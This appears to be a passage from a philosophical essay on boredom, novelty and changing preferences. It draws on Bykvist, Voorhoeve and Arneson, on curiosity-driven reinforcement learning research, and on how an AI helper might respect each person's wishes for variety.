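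Carlsmith worries mainly that Yudkowsky's argument applies to human beings as well as machines. Quite a few people, including several of his friends, approve of endlessly repeated bliss or of living in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, a future shaped by these people could be as worthless as one full of paperclips. Small disagreements could matter too. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it to contain nothing.

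One reply is that people would agree if they reflected long enough, and Carlsmith's friends would then see the importance of novelty. Carlsmith calls this a convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended. He doesn't conclude that other people's values are worthless, and he thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

Like Carlsmith's friends, the objector sees nothing wrong with endless bliss that nobody finds boring. But Bramble has more to fear from her than she has from Bramble. In the example, she would consider Bramble's varied future 95% as good as her own, while Bramble would consider her repetitive one almost a total loss. This holds only when many experiences are nearly as good as the best. If the best were worth 10 and all the others 1, the varied future would total 1,009, and she would lose about 90% of what she wanted.

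## Choosing which attitudes to novelty an agent should have

Suppose a woman who loves novelty can take a pill that would make her content to repeat one pleasant day for the rest of her life. She thinks she would lose something good by taking it, but afterwards she would be glad she had. If what is good for her depends on her own attitudes, she and anyone who offers her the pill need to know which of these attitudes to judge the pill by.

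### The self before the change and the self after it

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) describes someone who must choose between teaching philosophy in Oxford and playing the folk fiddle in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life he picks. By contrast, a bachelor in the same paper will wish he were single if he marries and wish he were married if he doesn't.

The woman with the pill is like the fiddler. Suppose she scores each life as a whole, with positive numbers for lives she likes and negative numbers for lives she dislikes:

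| | Varied life | Repetitive life |
|---|---|---|
| Her scores without the pill | 6 | −2 |
| Her scores with the pill | 3 | 9 |

She will lead the repetitive life if she takes the pill and the varied life if she doesn't. Bykvist thinks each possible self should judge only the life it leads, so he would compare the 6 with the 9 and conclude that the pill is better for her. He would ignore the −2 because it comes from the self who never leads the repetitive life.

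This method can overrule a preference that never changes. Suppose a different pill made her easier to please, so that she scored the varied life 8 and the repetitive one 6, instead of 0 and −2. If taking this pill also committed her to the repetitive life, Bykvist would say that she was better off taking it, since 6 is higher than 0, even though she would prefer the varied life with or without the pill. He accepts this because she would like the repetitive life if she took the pill, but would be indifferent to the varied life if she didn't.

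Bykvist assumes that the desires he compares are rational, autonomous and authentic, which might exclude some pills. He also allows that the method may apply only to lives that are equally desirable apart from what anyone wants. Anyone who thinks, like Bramble, that repeated pleasures add nothing to a life can therefore reject the result.

Perhaps the two selves would agree if each knew all the facts. The bachelor might stop wanting to marry once he learned that he wouldn't like it. Bykvist thinks learning the facts brings the selves to agree only when someone wants a thing on condition that he goes on wanting it, and ideals aren't like that. A man who wants to be honest wants to be honest even in a future where he has stopped caring about honesty, but most people want dinner tonight only if they will still be hungry. The objector in effect thinks that people want novelty the way they want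 dinner. If that is true of the woman, she has no reason to refuse the pill, but if novelty is one of her ideals, knowing that she won't miss it doesn't make the pill more attractive.

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, thinks that neither self's judgment should be decisive. He separates a person's "limited" preferences, which compare situations while her tastes stay the same, from her "extended" preferences, which also cover what tastes to have. In his example, Paul is a struggling artist who, on a scale from 0 to 1, rates his present life 0.8 and life as a successful banker with a banker's tastes 0.3. If he became that banker, he would rate the banker's life 1.

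If we judge by Paul's later values, turning him into a banker improves his life, and anything that helps him keep his love of art does him less good than business school would. This ignores the interest he has now, as an artist, in what sort of person he becomes. If we judge by his earlier values, we would benefit him by turning him back into an artist once he is a contented banker, although he would by then think it a disaster. Voorhoeve also considers averaging the two sets of values, weighted by how long Paul holds each. If Paul had been an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten, evening classes in art appreciation would be good for him even if he saw no value in them.

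Many changes of taste cause no such trouble. If a hedonist plans a fish dinner and then loses her taste for fish, she can switch to steak, because she has always ranked dinners by how much pleasure they give. Similarly, a man who listens to new music only for pleasure could lose interest in it and have no complaint, as long as old music pleased him as much.

Voorhoeve suggests judging people's lives by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognize, such as health, leisure and time with friends. He would also include whatever helps people keep or develop the tastes they want to have. The woman couldn't use this list to decide whether to take the pill, but it would count against giving her the pill without asking.

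*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines being married to Sam and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. In the adapted version, a pill would make him want only to know more about the world. He would leave Sam, his friends and his career, live modestly, and spend most of his time happily reading science. He would be happier over his lifetime than if he had refused the pill.

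The pill would give Arneson a great appetite for new knowledge, so nobody can object that his new life would be monotonous, but many people would still advise him to refuse. John Rawls objected that people who would trade any attachment for greater satisfaction are "bare persons". The essay adds that refusing wouldn't frustrate the desires the pill would have created, because they would never exist. It recommends "preference-affecting" views, on which it is good to satisfy people's preferences but not good in itself to create new, satisfied ones. On such a view, the 9 in the woman's table gives her no reason to take the pill.

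A woman choosing for herself has to start from her present attitudes, since she has no others. She may still learn from Bykvist's comparison how much she would like each life, but she can accept his answer and refuse to give up what she cares about. She could also try the pill for a month and decide after it wore off. She would again be judging as a lover of novelty, but she would remember the repetitive life instead of having to imagine it. O'Brien's studies suggest that people are bad at imagining such a life.

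### The exchange on editing boredom out

*Utopic Nightmares* tries to make editing emotions seem less strange. People already avoid company that fills them with anger or hatred, and the paper treats editing out boredom as a further step in the same direction. Some people might object that controlling their emotions would make life too predictable to be exciting. The paper's reply is that they could edit that reaction too.

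The author gives a similar answer about friendship. The author predicts that perfecting everyone's body, upbringing and values would leave a society of practically identical people, and was at first horrified by the thought. When a participant in the discussion objected that people enjoy having friends who aren't their clones, the author asked why they couldn't produce the same happiness directly. But this answer works just as well against every other value, including Arneson's love for Sam, so it can't show that novelty is easier to give up than love.

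Another participant thought there was no need to edit anything, because interesting problems never run out. No finite set of axioms settles every mathematical question, and music and dance may be just as inexhaustible. The author asked whether, if new truths did run out, this participant would accept the thrill of discovery without the discoveries, and the participant answered that they would rather die.

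The reply to that essay models an agent's feelings, R, as the change in its stock of possible futures, V, plus a constant, c. In this model, editing boredom improves the agent's feelings but doesn't change its situation. The reply also explains why c might be negative. An agent that only climbs can get stuck on a foothill, where every step leads down, even with a mountain nearby. Engineers sometimes let a search program make moves that look wrong so that it can escape, and boredom might help people escape in the same way.

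Some numbers show what this explanation needs. Suppose V is 50 on the foothill, 47 in the valley and 60 on the mountain, and the agent has two steps left:

| | Total feeling if c is −1 | Total feeling if c is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the foothill | −2 | 2 |
| Cross to the mountain | 8 | 12 |

Crossing is better by 10 in both columns. An agent that added up its feelings in advance would cross either way, so boredom would make it less happy without improving its decision. Boredom helps only an agent that reacts to how it feels now. If that agent moves whenever it feels bad, it leaves the foothill when c is −1 and stays there forever when c is +1, so the edit makes its situation worse.

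The engineer could avoid this by adding a rule, such as exploring whenever V hasn't risen for ten steps. The agent would then leave the foothill without being miserable. So the model supports the reply's point that feeling better is not the same as being better off, and also the objector's point that nobody needs the bad feeling itself.

A negative c also has a danger that the writer doesn't discuss. In the model, V falls to zero when the agent dies. If V is stuck at 50 and c is −1, the agent's feeling is −50 when it dies and −1 at every further dull step. Rather like Elina Makropulos, an agent that added up its feelings would prefer death to more than fifty dull steps.

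In the discussion that followed, a reader pointed out that the landscape itself changes, so an agent that stops on the highest peak may later find itself in a valley. The essay's author replied that people with complete control over what they sense can raise the ground under their feet instead of walking to a higher place. In the author's view, V matters only because of how it makes people feel, so once they control their feelings directly, they can ignore V. Someone else suggested filling the world with interesting things as a less drastic cure for boredom.

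### Tastes that depend on what came before

Few people want to remove all of their boredom. In Wei Dai's examples, his wife and a music lover each want to regain only one pleasure that has faded. But he warns that people who removed some kinds of boredom and kept the rest might end up doing the one thing that no longer bored them over and over.

Suppose a woman chooses each evening between a walk, a novel and her favourite song. At first they are worth 10, 9 and 8 to her, and each permanently loses 1 every time she chooses it. If she changed nothing about herself, she would rotate among them as their values fell. Suppose instead that she edits herself so that the song is always worth 8. After two walks and one novel, neither is worth more to her than the song, and she never again has a reason to choose anything else.

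She enjoys her evenings more than she would have without the edit, so the objector will see nothing wrong. Wei Dai's warning matters to people who value variety, or who have other reasons for walking, such as their health. If walks and novels recovered their appeal after a rest, she would sometimes go back to them, and the edit would do less harm. Wei Dai guesses that after careful thought people would reduce some kinds of boredom rather than eliminate them.

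A better edit would account for how people's tastes depend on what they have recently had. Stuart Armstrong, who studies how an AI could learn human preferences, observes in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* that a person may want oranges only if she has been eating apples all week. Someone who wants an apple today may wrongly believe that she will want one tomorrow, and a designer who asked her only once might build an agent that kept buying her apples indefinitely. Armstrong recommends assessing people's preferences over a period of time in practice, although in theory one moment could be enough if the person also has a preference about her preferences, such as wanting to be able to follow different tastes at different times.

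The woman could write this kind of condition into her edit, so that the song moves her fully whenever she hasn't heard it for a week, and much less if she heard it last night. She would then never lose her enjoyment of the song for good, but on most evenings she would choose the walks and novels instead.

Armstrong's wish to follow different tastes at different times isn't quite a wish for novelty. Someone could have this wish and be happy to find that they wanted apples every day for a year. One commenter thinks wishes like this are essential to any correct account of what people want, and expects them to be quite inconsistent. The commenter adds that many people strongly want to be free to follow whims they can't explain.

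### Five designs

A designer, or a woman who could edit her own mind, has at least five options. She could keep boredom as it is. She could remove it, along with the fading of pleasure. She could exempt chosen duties and loves and go on getting bored with everything else. She could lose the feeling but adopt variety as an aim that she approves of on reflection. Or she could seek novelty only as a means, when it is likely to bring her more of something else. The table runs each option through a tax form, a loved song, a single game that she could play forever but that has nothing left to teach her, and a world that keeps changing:

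| Design | Tax form | Loved song | Endless game | Changing world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep boredom | Finishes late and restless | Gets tired of it | Gets bored and leaves | Keeps trying new things |
| Remove boredom | Finishes calmly | Loves it every time | May play forever | May stick to old habits |
| Exempt duties and loves | Finishes calmly | Loves it, perhaps to excess | Gets bored and leaves | Adapts, except where exempt |
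| Aim at variety | Finishes calmly | Loves it, and plays other music too | Decides to leave | Explores as planned |
| Novelty as a means | Finishes if it pays | Plays it if nothing scores higher | Stays if it scores highest | Explores while it pays |

Removing boredom from an agent is less dangerous in a changing world than it looks. A shopkeeper who never tires of her stock will still notice when customers stop buying it. She is more likely to miss a product that would sell better, because she won't look for one while the old stock sells well enough.

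An exemption from boredom can remain in place after the reason for it is gone. A clerk who makes herself unable to get bored with stamping forms may go on stamping them contentedly after everyone has stopped reading them. She could avoid this by exempting the job from boredom for only a year at a time.

A person who aims for variety could plan to try new things without feeling any desire to, like the student who thinks he should read unfamiliar authors but finds it a chore. For this design to work, she must still enjoy new things when she meets them. She must also decide how much variety is enough, which she doesn't have to do now because boredom prompts her to seek something new.

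If an agent values novelty as a means, much depends on when it stops seeking it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that adding a reward for exploring changes the problem an artificial agent is solving. If the reward never fades, the agent may keep exploring when it is no longer useful. Byrnes's designer would avoid this by letting boredom fade as the agent grows up. But a successful agent of this kind would never leave the endless game.

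Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a formula that falls between keeping boredom and removing it. It is for an agent that picks its own goals and should neither settle on one nor go round in circles among a few. The agent is drawn to goals that will turn out better than it expects:

appeal = actual worth − (1 − a) × expected worth

Here a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is 1, the agent cares only about worth and never tires of anything. If a is 0, it cares only about pleasant surprises, and a song it knows perfectly has no appeal to it.

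Suppose a is 0.3. A song is worth 10 and the agent expects it to be worth 10, so its appeal is 10 − 0.7 × 10 = 3. A new game is worth 5 but the agent expects only 1, so its appeal is 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 4.3, and the agent chooses the game. Once the agent knows what the game is worth, the game's appeal falls to 5 − 0.7 × 5 = 1.5 and the agent goes back to the song. It has tried something new and still loves the song, and the formula doesn't require it to feel bad.

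The formula also makes self-deception less rewarding. An agent that convinced itself everything was wonderful would expect everything to be wonderful, and would stop getting pleasant surprises. This protection is weaker when a is close to 1. The agent must also predict which things will surprise it, which is hard for something it hasn't tried. Gershman says the proposal isn't yet a practical algorithm.

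Under a second-order theory, a person should choose the design she would want to live with after informed and careful thought, so the best design differs from person to person. Edith, the biology student who counts grass, should keep her boredom if she likes having an impatient mind. Someone who could lose all interest in novelty without thinking she had lost anything good should remove her boredom. Exemptions suit the music lover and the wife, whose complaints are about particular things. The aim of variety suits a woman who values new experience and sees boredom only as an alarm. Seeking novelty as a means suits someone who wouldn't mind repeating herself forever if that got her everything else she wanted.

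To recommend removal to most people, the objector would have to show that those people would choose it after thinking about the song, the game and the changing world, not just the tax form.

### When two things count as the same

Every design except removal needs a way to tell whether an agent is doing the same thing again. If the measure is too fine, almost anything counts as new. A screen with only 100 pixels, each either black or white, can show about 10³⁰ different pictures, so an agent that wanted pictures it had never seen would practically never run out. If the measure is too coarse, almost nothing counts as new. For example, if all music is classified as "sounds", a song that a person has never heard isn't new to her. Yudkowsky's chess program makes this mistake when it inspects its own code and classifies every game as the same few steps.

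A designer can measure novelty by counting how often the agent has met each kind of thing. When there are more possible objects than an agent could ever meet, the result depends completely on how the designer groups them, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents to play games without access to the score, rewarding them only for surprise, measured by how badly an agent had predicted what would happen next. One agent found 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

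How much detail the agents tried to predict made a large difference. Agents that predicted a simplified summary of the picture did better than those that tried to predict every pixel, which did badly, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated their errors. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that the game program began changing its background colours at random.

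Burda and colleagues then put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel at random. Nobody can predict the next channel, so the television never stops being surprising. The television drastically slowed the agents' learning, though some still learned to reach the goal after long training. Like Yudkowsky's recoloured video game, it keeps changing without giving the agent anything to learn.

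Several newer methods reward the agent for learning. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, use

reward = present error − error that will remain after learning

If the agent's prediction error on the television is 5 and will always be 5, the agent gets no reward for watching it. If its error in an unfamiliar room is 4 and could fall to 0, the agent gets a reward of 4 at first and less as it gets to know the room. A second network estimates the error that will remain. This is easier than predicting the picture because the network only has to learn how predictable each thing is. In a small grid world that mixed learnable and random events, this agent learned faster and more accurately than agents rewarded for surprise or for visiting rarely seen places.

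Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward an agent when its predictions improve from one round of training to the next. In one test, an agent drove a car in a valley and could also choose an action that froze the car and displayed random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 combinations and recorded how many the agent visited:

| What the agent gets rewarded for | Without random numbers | With random numbers |
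|---|---|---|
| Improving its predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several prediction models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Surprise at things it can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Rewarding improvement did best when the agent could distract itself, but four of the other six methods beat it when there was no distraction. Its lead over rewarding surprise is much clearer than its lead over rewarding disagreement, which may be due to chance because there were only five runs and its results varied by about 15 points.

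In the difficult game Montezuma's Revenge, the reward for improvement shrank as the agent ran out of things to learn, then jumped when it reached a part of the game it had never seen. A signal like this would suit a designer who wants an agent to leave a game once it has nothing left to learn there, and to take an interest in a changing world.

Some agents can't measure their own learning in this way. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) considers models that learn from their input without changing their internal settings. It shows that such a model's prediction errors don't in general reveal its progress, because measuring progress requires predicting events again after the model has seen them.

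Learning progress also comes too late to guide a choice, because the agent finds out what it learned only after spending the effort. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress can predict future progress. In their mathematical model, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. This gives an agent a reason to leave a game if it has learned nothing from it for a long time, even though it can't prove that there is nothing left to learn.

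If novelty is defined by learning, what counts as the same depends on who is learning. Bhaskara and Wang note that for a limited agent, the error that will remain includes anything it cannot learn. A fugue would then be no more novel than the television to a listener who could never follow it. A song would be no more novel than the tax form to someone who loves it and knows it by heart, although she may have good reason to play it again.

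Some designers use a language model to judge what is new. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses one to compare each new task with the three most similar old ones and judge whether it is "interestingly new". *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated communities of AI agents, uses a model to score the things the agents make. The model's instructions are to ignore superficial changes and give zero to anything that repeats an old theme or structure. A judge that followed them would not count the recoloured pixels as new.

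But such judges can be unstable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as judges of the novelty of research ideas. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, without saying which, could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The same wording made one judge more accurate and another less so, and giving the judges more time to reason helped little. Judging a research idea is probably harder than noticing a repeated meal, but an agent that relied on such a judge might change its idea of a varied life whenever someone rephrased the question.

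*GENIE* (2026) separately scores how unusual a short story's plot, setting, style and other features are compared with a stated collection of stories. Paraphrasing a story should leave the scores unchanged, and in tests it made no significant difference. The method deliberately gives no overall score, so a designer would still have to decide whether a familiar plot set on Mars is new enough. It also has a version of the noisy television problem, because completely incoherent stories can score as highly novel, so the researchers filtered them out first.

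No single level of detail for judging whether something is new suits every purpose. A film critic and a child can disagree about whether two cartoons are the same without either being wrong. A designer can rule out random noise and recoloured pixels as novelty for nearly everyone, but beyond that she has to ask whose experience the agent is supposed to keep from becoming repetitive.

### An agent that wants novelty and an agent that wants people to have it

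A robot that reads to children at bedtime might value novelty for its own sake. When a girl asks for the same story for the fortieth night in a row, this robot wants to read something else. Another robot might never tire of anything, but care whether the girl has the new experiences she wants. It reads the story again, and brings home a new book when she is ready for one.

Designers could easily confuse these robots, because both have a preference for novelty. Yudkowsky fears that a powerful mind might fill everyone's future with replays, and the second kind of robot could address that fear without ever being bored. Giving a robot boredom of its own wouldn't address it, because the robot might keep itself entertained with new mathematics and leave people to repeat one day forever.

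The second robot has to judge sameness by the girl's standard, not its own. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that people and artificial systems may be able to learn from different things, because they learn differently and know different things. A robot that could read a library in an afternoon might think the girl had run out of books when she had read only a few. Language models have learned a lot about what people find interesting, which helps, but the girl may not be typical.

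A robot that tried only to maximize the novelty in people's lives would be a nuisance. It would hide the girl's favourite book and replace a man's Friday curry with something he had never eaten. If it were powerful enough, it might find it easiest to make people crave new things, as the pill does to Arneson.

A second-order theory recommends that a robot serving people support the attitudes to novelty that each person would want to have after informed and careful thought. The robot should learn these over time, as Armstrong suggests, since one answer on a dull evening might mislead it. It should also leave people able to change their minds, as Voorhoeve's list requires. It could help the woman with the tax form concentrate until she had signed it, and still tell her about the exhibition in the morning. It wouldn't have to settle whether everyone values novelty, because it can treat people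 differently if the objector is right about some of them and wrong about others.

The theory is much less useful for deciding whether a robot should want novelty for its own sake, since the designer can't consult the robot before it exists. A preference-affecting view doesn't help either, because a new mind has no earlier attachments to protect. If the designer follows her own second-order desires, she might want to create a fellow explorer, or just a robot that reliably reads bedtime stories.

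The theory does count against building a robot that gets bored with its work and wishes it didn't. That robot would be in the same position as the woman with the tax form, and its designer would have put it there. If its job is to read the same story every night, the designer could have it seek novelty only as a means, for example to find out which books the girl likes. If she wants a robot that loves new things for their own sake, she should also make it glad to be like that and give it work with something left to discover.
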